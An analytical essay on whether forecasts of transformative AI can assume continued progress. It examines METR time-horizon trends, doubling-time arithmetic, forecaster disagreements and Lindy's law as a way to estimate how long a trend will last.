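# Can forecasts of transformative AI assume that progress will continue?

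## The argument from continued progress

Many forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive start from how fast AI is improving. The forecaster observes that AI systems have improved rapidly for years, knows of nothing that is about to stop this, and infers that AGI is near. This inference is called the continuation argument. A corollary that often comes up in debate is that anyone who denies that AGI is near must think progress is about to halt.

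AGI means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so two people who both predict AGI by 2028 may be predicting different things. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A system might have that effect without being AGI, for instance by automating scientific research while still being bad at much ordinary office work.

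### Two doors

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris asked his audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines. Harris could think of few things that would cause this, because intelligence and automation are so valuable that people will keep improving them if they can. He argued that "something would have to destroy civilization as we know it", such as a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. The damage would also have to prevent further improvement permanently. Behind the second door, improvement continues until people build machines smarter than themselves. Those machines then improve themselves, with the risk of what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

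Harris based this argument on three assumptions and challenged doubters to find fault with one of them. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, as brains made of ordinary atoms demonstrate. The second is that people will keep improving their machines. The third is that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence, so machines that overtake them could go much further.

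Harris concluded that superhuman AI will come eventually, but he did not set a date. He told the audience that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone." When AI researchers reassured people that superhuman AI was 50 or 100 years off, he called this a non sequitur, since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely.

### From "eventually" to "soon"

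The later version of the argument replaces "eventually" with "soon", so it depends heavily on the rate of progress, which proponents estimate from measured trends.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an early version of this argument in June 2024 as *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He began with compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Much of the progress in AI has come from scaling, or using more compute, more data and larger models. He cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as it had used for GPT-2 in 2019. He put the long-run growth of training compute at about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. He estimated that better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance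 with less compute, added roughly as much again. He also included "unhobbling", his word for changes, such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step, that unlock abilities it already has.

In his rough comparison, four years of this had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He calculated that compute and algorithmic efficiency combined would increase another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, producing a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He wrote that expecting a model to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by then required only believing "in straight lines on a graph."

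Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reasoned in much the same way in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. If exponential progress continues, he argued, AI will surpass people at practically every task within a few years at most. He said this progress was not certain to continue, but that a decade-long track record supported it. He sets a higher bar than AGI. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once.

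Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a still simpler method, among others, in their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, without assuming that AI would speed up its own development any further, and projected a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

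In these arguments, a quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity that starts at 1 and has a doubling time of seven months reaches 1,024 after ten doublings, which take just under six years. If it grew linearly instead, by 1 every seven months, it would reach 11 in the same time. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps up multiply the value by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is where Aschenbrenner's phrase comes from.

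### How researchers compute a time horizon

The trend people now cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its chart plots the "time horizon" of the leading models against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), techno-optimists have seized on the chart to claim that AGI is close.

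*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Others take eight hours or more. In one task in the middle of the range, the person or model gets files containing the same data in two formats, and has to work out the conversion rules and write a short program that applies them.

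The researchers first timed people. They paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and took an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeeded. For the data-conversion program this came to 56 minutes. For 21 tasks without human attempts they used their own estimates. Next they ran each AI model on each task about eight times and recorded every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the researchers described that decline with a curve:

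$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the model's probability of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The researchers choose the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside the brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

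Kwa and colleagues found that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. They also found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the factor were five, o3 would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks. On the same curve, it would succeed about 64% of the time on a task as long as the data-conversion program and about 22% of the time on an eight-hour task.

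METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, addresses two common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human experts, not how long the model works; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

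The trend comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. About six years later, o3's was 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or between eleven and twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues used all the leading models over this period to estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Growth has since quickened. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a longest horizon of 27 hours among public models.

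### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. AI capability is rising at a measured rate.
2. That rate will persist unless something stops it.
3. Nothing known will stop it soon.
4. At that rate, AGI is a few years off.
5. Therefore AGI will probably arrive within a few years.

The corollary is that anyone who rejects the conclusion is predicting a halt.

Few proponents set out the argument this way, and most hedge on at least one step, as Amodei does about whether the exponential trend will continue. But each step has its own support and raises its own question.

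METR's measurements and the growth in compute are the usual support for the opening premise. The "few years" in the fourth premise also comes from them, but it requires a further assumption about which time horizon would correspond to AGI. Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, suggests a horizon of one year. People may be able to split even very complex problems into pieces that would each take a person a year, in which case a model with a year-long horizon might be able to solve any problem in its field that a human can. Going from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings, which would take just under two years at the recent pace and a little over three and a half at the older pace of seven months per doubling. The claim to test here is that rising scores on such tasks amount to progress towards general intelligence.

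The second premise sets a default, and several questions bear on it. One is what a forecaster should assume about a trend that nobody fully understands. A popular candidate is Lindy's law, the rule that one should expect something of unknown lifespan to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Another question is whether the data can reveal that growth is about to level off. The alternative to an exponential that critics usually have in mind is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

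$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

The quantity *y* rises towards a ceiling *L*. Long before the time *t*₀ it grows almost exactly exponentially, at rate *k*. At *t*₀, the inflection point, it has reached half the ceiling and is growing by its largest amount per period; after that each period adds less than the one before. The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows such a path, because the disease runs out of people to infect. (METR's success curve uses the same function for a different purpose, to describe how one model's chances fall as tasks get longer.)

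Another way to test the default is to check how well past technology trends predicted what came next, and how often technologies have stagnated. To estimate whether a trend that has lasted seven years will last another three, a forecaster can collect comparable past trends and count how many did. The share that lasted is called a base rate, and the set of cases collected is the reference class. The base rate can depend on whether the reference class includes steam engines, aircraft speeds and computer chips, or only chips.

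Proponents support the third premise, that nothing known will stop progress soon, by pointing to the absence of visible obstacles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw "no clear bottlenecks in the way" of AI that fully takes over its own improvement, while allowing that developers could still hit some. Aschenbrenner had examined one possible obstacle in detail, which was that developers were running out of internet text to train on. He conceded that progress would plateau without something new, but he expected developers to find ways around the problem. Whether the premise holds depends on what AI progress requires and how long the supply of chips, money, data and new ideas can keep growing.

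Harris's first door is an early version of the corollary, since the only alternative he offered to superhuman machines was that progress stops. The blogger Scott Alexander was more careful. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he placed the burden of proof on whoever claims that the trend will never reach a particular level. In a halt, capability stops rising. In a slowdown, it rises more slowly than before, and in a continuation it rises at the recent rate. The corollary is correct only if anyone who doubts that AGI is a few years away must expect a halt.

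## Whether denying near-term AGI means predicting a halt

The corollary rests on a valid inference. If continued progress would bring AGI within a few years, then anyone who thinks AGI won't arrive that soon must think progress won't continue. But "progress will continue" has to mean that it continues at about the recent rate, because otherwise no date follows from it. So someone who denies near-term AGI only has to expect progress to fall short of that rate, which could happen if it slowed without halting.

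The claim that continued progress would bring AGI soon is also open to challenge. It holds only if AGI is close enough to reach within a few years at the recent rate and what is increasing is what AGI requires. Someone who rejects either assumption can expect the measured trend to continue for decades and still think AGI is far off.

### Distance and rate

The time until AGI arrives is the distance left to cover divided by the rate of progress:

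$$T = \frac{D}{r}$$

If the rate changes, *r* is its average over the whole period. "Not soon" can be true in four ways: progress halts, progress slows, the rate holds but the distance is larger than proponents assume, or the progress is in something other than what AGI needs. Only a halt corresponds to Harris's first door.

AI progress can slow enough to delay a forecast milestone by a year or two without halting. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its numerical predictions with events and found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, they calculated, the same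 transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in. At either pace, progress was continuing, though more slowly than the scenario predicted.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) disputes both how far AI has to go and how fast it is improving. He compared the time horizons that benchmark scores imply with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in real work at those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than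 extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If so, the lag is growing. He calls current AI's capabilities impressive, and his argument doesn't require them to stop improving.

The remaining possibility is that AGI needs an ability that the trend doesn't measure. If it needs several abilities, the one that takes longest sets the date:

$$T = \max_i \frac{D_i}{r_i}$$

Coding might reach the required level in two years while another required ability takes twenty. If models weren't improving at all in one of these abilities, AGI would never arrive, however quickly the others improved. That wouldn't be a halt either, because progress in that ability would never have begun. Judgment in open-ended work may be one such ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered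 none of them useful.

### Why "eventually" sets no date

Harris's two doors nearly cover all the possibilities because he concluded only that superhuman AI would arrive at some point. Denying that means saying it will never arrive, and a permanent halt is the most obvious way for that to happen. His argument is as compatible with AGI in 2066 as in 2028. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends word that it will reach Earth in 50 years, to argue that people should feel some urgency even with that long to wait.

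Even if progress never stops, AI might not eventually reach human level. Suppose a system scores 60 on some scale where humans score 110, and it gains 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third, and half as much each year after that. It improves every year forever but never gets past 100. Harris assumed that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence, which is probably right, but a given line of research may have a much lower limit. His argument works if the yearly gains don't shrink too fast, or if people find a new approach whenever an old one nears its limit.

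People who doubt short timelines often grant that science will produce AGI if it continues for long enough, but ask why the evidence should point to 7 years instead of 17, 70 or 170. AI would be making progress in all four cases, so answering them requires estimates of how much more progress AGI requires and how fast that progress is happening.

### The calculation for time horizons

METR's data supply a rate, and a distance to anyone willing to say which time horizon would amount to AGI. Because horizons grow by doubling, the natural unit of distance is the number of doublings still to go. With a present horizon *H*₀, a threshold *H*\* and a doubling time *τ*,

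$$T = \tau \, \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

Fox's threshold is a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, a gap of 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the threshold would be reached 22 months later, in September 2028.

Other thresholds are just as defensible. One working month (167 hours) is enough for an employee to finish a fair-sized project. One hundred working years (200,000 hours), which a hundred people work in a year, might be a better threshold if AGI has to replace a whole research group and not only one researcher.

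A forecaster also has to choose a rate of progress. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates of the doubling time to about 196 days over the whole record, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling time of seven months is therefore close to the long-run pace. Twelve months would be slower than any of METR's estimates and more than three times as long as the recent 3.6 months. The table gives the number of months from November 2026 until the best public models reach each threshold.

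| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 | 32 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 | 75 |
| Century of work (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 | 90 | 154 |

The dates in the middle row range from September 2028 to early 2033, and progress continues in every case. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, from 27 hours to more than five months of work.

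The threshold matters as much as the rate. Raising it from a working month to a century of work adds three years at the recent pace and ten at the slowest, where each doubling takes longer. Two people could agree about every measurement METR has made and still disagree by more than a decade, with one expecting AGI in the second half of 2027 and the other in 2039.

The same formula gives a partial answer to the question about 7, 17, 70 or 170 years. If the threshold is a century of work, time horizons would have to double about every six and a half months on average for AGI to arrive in 7 years, and about every 16 months for it to arrive in 17. It is hard to tell from the evidence which of those rates is right. But for AGI to take 70 years, each doubling would have to take more than five years, and for it to take 170, each would have to take 13. Someone who believes in the longer dates would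 have a better case arguing that time horizons are the wrong measure than arguing that they will grow so slowly.

### How much the inputs can vary

The starting figure of 27 hours is uncertain, but this has a limited effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

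Requiring greater reliability adds a somewhat longer delay. An AI that fails half the time isn't a substitute for most employees. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. If that gap still holds, requiring 80% adds between two and two and a half doublings, which would take seven to nine months at the recent pace and two years or more with a doubling time of twelve months.

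The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, but evidence suggests they differ. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. This is a reason to be careful with growth rates that include the easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain the recent speed, though, because o3 already had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and all frontier growth since then has been on longer tasks.

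Small changes in the rate also build up. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% longer than the one before. The horizon then reaches a century of work after 87 months instead of 46. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon gets there in 27 months and passes every threshold within three years, because the intervals add up to no more than 36 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how strongly to expect this second kind of growth, called superexponential, as one of the main disagreements among people who forecast from METR's data.

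They name the threshold as the other big weakness of forecasting from time horizons. They were trying to date the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than AGI, but they wrote that it is still unclear which time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had revised both inputs. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the simple formula, cutting the required horizon to a third saves 1.6 doublings, or about six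 months at his new rate. That part of the change came from his judgment about what automating a job requires, which no measurement of the trend could have settled.

By August the group preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, because they were less uncertain about what speed-up would count as full automation. The simplest version of their model again divides the remaining distance by the rate of progress. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Here the result depends heavily on the starting value. If the speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the excess would have to grow from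 0.04 to 19, and the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

The three forecasters then adjusted their forecasts for everything else they knew. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Eli Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three have shortened their forecasts since. But in August, Lifland, one of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress, gave a 10% chance that coding would still not be automated in 44 years' time.

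### What someone who denies AGI within five years has to believe

The argument still has considerable force even if denying near-term AGI doesn't mean predicting a halt. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would double almost 17 times in five years. That would multiply it by about 100,000, to 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of work. Someone who expects normal progress but thinks AGI is decades away has to explain why a system that succeeds at half of the tasks of that length would still not be AGI. Saying that progress will be normal doesn't explain this. If "normal" means the recent rate, the time horizon would still reach 1,400 years. If it means the rate at which most technologies improve, the person is predicting a large slowdown and has to give reasons for it.

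The slowdown needed to delay AGI past November 2031 depends on the threshold for AGI. If AGI corresponds to a working year, doublings would have to take at least 9.7 months on average, 2.7 times as long as they take now. If it corresponds to a century of work, an average of 4.7 months is enough. Someone can also combine milder claims about the pace and the threshold. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach about 10,000 hours in five years, so someone who expects a return to that pace need only believe that AGI requires a horizon of more than five working years.

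A critic who relies on a missing ability has to say what it is and why AI will still lack it in five years. Proponents usually reply that AI will help find whatever it lacks. Lifland and colleagues cited METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the feedback is that strong, *r* could well go up, and a critic who considers only reasons for it to fall is ignoring that possibility. The reply is weaker if AI research depends on the missing ability, as it does on choosing which questions are worth pursuing.

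It also matters how firm the denial is. Someone who says "I'm not convinced AGI within five years is likely" is making a much weaker claim than someone who says it is very unlikely, and doesn't have to choose between a slowdown, a higher threshold and a missing ability. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that the recent rate will hold, a 70% chance that the threshold is within reach if it does, and a 70% chance that time horizons capture what AGI needs if both of those are true. She then thinks each step of the argument is more likely to hold than not, but that there is only about a 34% chance that all three hold. Her overall probability of AGI in five years should be somewhat higher, since it might arrive by another route. She can hold this view without predicting a halt or any particular obstacle.

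The strong claim needs more support than the weak one, and uncertainty can't provide it. If nobody can know how long AGI will take, then nobody can know that the chance of it within five years is below 10%. Critics sometimes defend the weak claim when challenged and then assert the strong one again.

With these corrections, the corollary is weaker but true. Anyone who thinks AGI will probably not arrive within five years must think it probable that at least one of three things is true: progress will slow down or stop, AGI is much further along the trend than proponents assume, or AGI needs an ability that the trend doesn't track and that isn't improving fast enough. Proponents can fairly ask which of these a critic has in mind and how likely the critic thinks each one is, but they can't assume that the critic expects a halt.

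### Constant level and constant rate

Critics can also be mistaken if they treat "no change" as the neutral forecast. When something is changing, "things will go on as they are" can mean that its level will stay the same or that its rate of change will. A ten-year-old who is 140 cm tall and growing by 6 cm a year will be about 146 cm tall next year. Someone who predicts 140 cm as a cautious guess is predicting that the child will stop growing, and the original corollary would fairly describe that forecast.

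At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who treated that level as the status quo would have predicted five hours for December. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that treated the rate of growth as the status quo. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought 24 was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast based on the rate was close, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of five.

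It is easy to make the same mistake with lists of things that AI can't do. A long list of current failures is good evidence that AI is far from AGI, but no evidence of how fast it is getting closer. The list can't support a date unless it is compared with one from a year or two earlier.

A constant rate isn't a safe assumption over every period. The ten-year-old would be 260 cm tall at thirty if growth continued at 6 cm a year. What counts as a constant rate also depends on the scale. On the recent trend, the horizon rose from 13.5 hours to 27 in the 3.6 months before November, or 3.75 hours a month. It will reach a working year in about 44 years if it keeps adding the same number of hours each month, but in 22 months if it keeps the same doubling time. Past growth fits a constant doubling time better, since the horizon grew by about a minute and a half per month on average from GPT-2 to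 o3, and by well over an hour per month from o3 to November 2026.

That record shows which scale has suited time horizons so far, but not how fast AI has been getting more capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting the wall" need a scale on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmark scores and time horizons are related to capability, but equal steps in them may be unequal steps in what an AI can do. A critic who feels that each new model is a smaller advance than the last, and a proponent who points to a steady doubling time, may therefore both be describing the same models accurately. Only the doubling time matters for when horizons reach 2,000 hours, but whether AGI arrives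 then depends on what an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could do.

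## What to assume about a trend nobody can explain

A forecaster who projects a constant rate of growth still has to decide how long it will last. The best way to decide is to understand what drives the growth, but forecasters only partly understand what drives it in AI. In his Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, Scott Alexander notes that forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new ways to produce training data, and they don't know why scaling laws hold or whether those laws might stop holding.

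In the same post, from May 2026, Alexander argued that people who say the trend will never reach some frightening level either have a model of AI progress or are treating AI as a black box. Those with a model, he said, should show it, give its figures for data-centre growth and algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models such as the AI Futures Project's go wrong. He asked why those without one don't default to Lindy's law. He dated the trend from 2019, which most people treat, somewhat arbitrarily, as the start of the "scaling era". It was therefore seven years old and, by the law, should last about seven more, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

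### Where the 22% comes from

According to Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982. The name comes from an anecdote about the regulars at Lindy's Deli, who predicted how long a comedian's career would last from his exposure so far. The usual derivation comes from *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), a *Nature* paper by the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Nick Bostrom's book chapter *The Doomsday Argument* quotes one of Gott's examples. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and had no reason to think he had come at a special point in its existence. There was therefore a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half, in which case the wall would stand for between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit, within that range.

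To turn this into a formula, let *a* be the trend's age and *T* its total lifespan, which nobody knows yet. If people observe the trend at a random moment, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*T* is no larger than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance that a random number between 0 and 1 falls below a given value equals that value, so

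$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 58% chance of lasting at least five more.

Alexander supports the rule with an intuition about geysers. Someone who knows nothing about geysers passes one with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a long wait. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely, and the formula puts the probability at 86%. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Kierland and Monton (2005) find faults in the details of Gott's argument but defend a weaker version of its conclusion, that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely.

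Gott preferred to give 95% intervals, which run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. He tested them on all 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his *Nature* paper came out. The 40 that had closed by the time of *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) had all done so within their intervals. The intervals also held for about 94.5% of the 313 world leaders in office that day. They were accurate, but they are very wide. For AI in May 2026, the interval ran from 66 days to 273 years, which includes almost any forecast anyone has made.

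### The median and the mean

The seven further years are the median, as Alexander says, but he also describes them as what happens "on average", and the mean is infinite. The formula gives the trend a 7% chance of lasting at least another 93 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting at least another 993, and the contributions of such long futures to the mean add up without limit. Counting every future longer than 100 years as exactly 100 gives a mean of 19 years. A cap of 1,000 years gives 35.

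The short-term risk also depends on whether we assume that the mean or the median remaining life of a trend equals its present age. Ord shows that only one of them can always do so. Mandelbrot's original wording was about the average. If the mean equals the age, the chance of lasting *t* more years is the square of the formula above. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is just under three years.

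### When the trend began

The answer depends even more on the start date. Alexander's choice of 2019 is reasonable, but so are several other years. The deep-learning boom began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers.

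| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning boom, 2012 | 14 years | 12% | 74% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 64% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1 year 8 months | 55% | 25% |

A forecaster who knew nothing about AI couldn't choose between these rows. Someone who thinks deep learning as a whole drives progress will date the trend from 2012, while someone who thinks recent gains come mostly from training models to reason will date it from 2024. Either choice assumes a simple model of AI progress, so the second half of Alexander's dilemma requires some of the knowledge it is supposed to do without.

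The probability also depends on which pace is assumed. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run, but the recent doubling time of 3.6 months belongs to a much younger trend. If the faster pace began at the start of 2024, it was nearly three years old in November 2026. At that pace, the best public models need 22 more months to reach a horizon of one working year, and the formula gives a 61% chance that the pace will last that long. At the older pace they need 43 months, and the formula gives that trend, counted from the start of 2019, a 69% chance of lasting long enough. A forecaster who combines the age of the older trend with the pace of the newer one gets a higher probability than either trend justifies.

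Alexander's median is for the time before a trend "changes shape". A trend can change shape by speeding up or slowing down, so his 22% covers both.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached nearly the same result early in the nineteenth century without assuming anything about when people look. He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, and putting each one back. If every possible mixture was equally likely at the start, then after *n* white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(*n* + 2).

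For a trend, each year of growth counts as a white ball and the year it ends as a black one. After seven years the chance that the trend ends in the eighth is 1/9. More generally, let *p* be the unknown chance of its ending in any one year. Averaging over all values of *p* between 0 and 1 gives the chance that it survives *m* more years:

$$P(m \text{ more years}) = \frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

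With *n* = 7 and *m* = 2 this is 8/10, so there is a 20% chance that the trend ends within two years. The result is slightly below 22% because it counts in whole years. Counting in months, with *n* = 84 and *m* = 24, gives 22%.

In Laplace's version, the trend has the same chance of ending every year. The forecaster's estimate of that chance falls as the trend continues, because a long run of growth is evidence against a high one. Ord uses this to show that Lindy's law can hold for things that aren't getting more robust, and even for some that are wearing out. The law can therefore apply to AI progress even if seven good years haven't made it any less likely to be interrupted.

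### Whether people observe trends at random

People seldom come across a trend at a random moment. Gott wouldn't apply his formula to a marriage at the wedding, because the guests are there to see it begin. With AI, people probably tend to notice the trend late instead. Few people were charting AI time horizons when GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the chart became famous only after years of growth had made it striking. If the audience for a trend doubles every year until the trend ends, about half of the total attention comes in the last year, so a typical observer would be close to the end, however old the trend was.

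Other kinds of selection favour long trends. Bostrom points out that an observer who might have looked before a process began or after it ended is more likely to find a long process under way than a short one. Finding a process under way is therefore some evidence that it is long-lived.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008) makes a more basic criticism of Gott's derivation in *Predicting future duration from present age*. He accepts that half of all processes under way at a random moment are in the first half of their lives, but points out that this applies before a particular process's age is known. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on the probabilities the forecaster initially gave to lifespans longer than that age. It matches Gott's formula only if the initial probability of a lifespan *T* falls in proportion to 1/*T*², as it must if the forecaster has no idea whether such processes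 last for days, years or centuries. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best bet when, and only when, no time scale can be identified.

The question then becomes how long people think such trends last, rather than how they come to observe AI progress. The answer makes little difference over the next couple of years. Suppose one forecaster thinks such trends have the same chance of ending every year and last ten years on average, while another thinks every total lifespan up to 15 years is equally likely. After seven years of growth, the first gives an 18% chance that the trend will end within two more years and the second gives 25%, so Alexander's 22% falls between them. The forecasts differ far more over longer periods. The chance that the trend lasts 20 more years is 26% under Lindy's law, 14% for the first forecaster and zero for the second.

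### Obstacles and other knowledge

Information about a particular case can easily override the law. A driver who has covered 100 metres and sees a wall ten metres ahead shouldn't expect to cover another 100. In Bostrom's example, a terrorist who has the explosives ready to destroy Stonehenge tonight shouldn't predict that it will last thousands more years.

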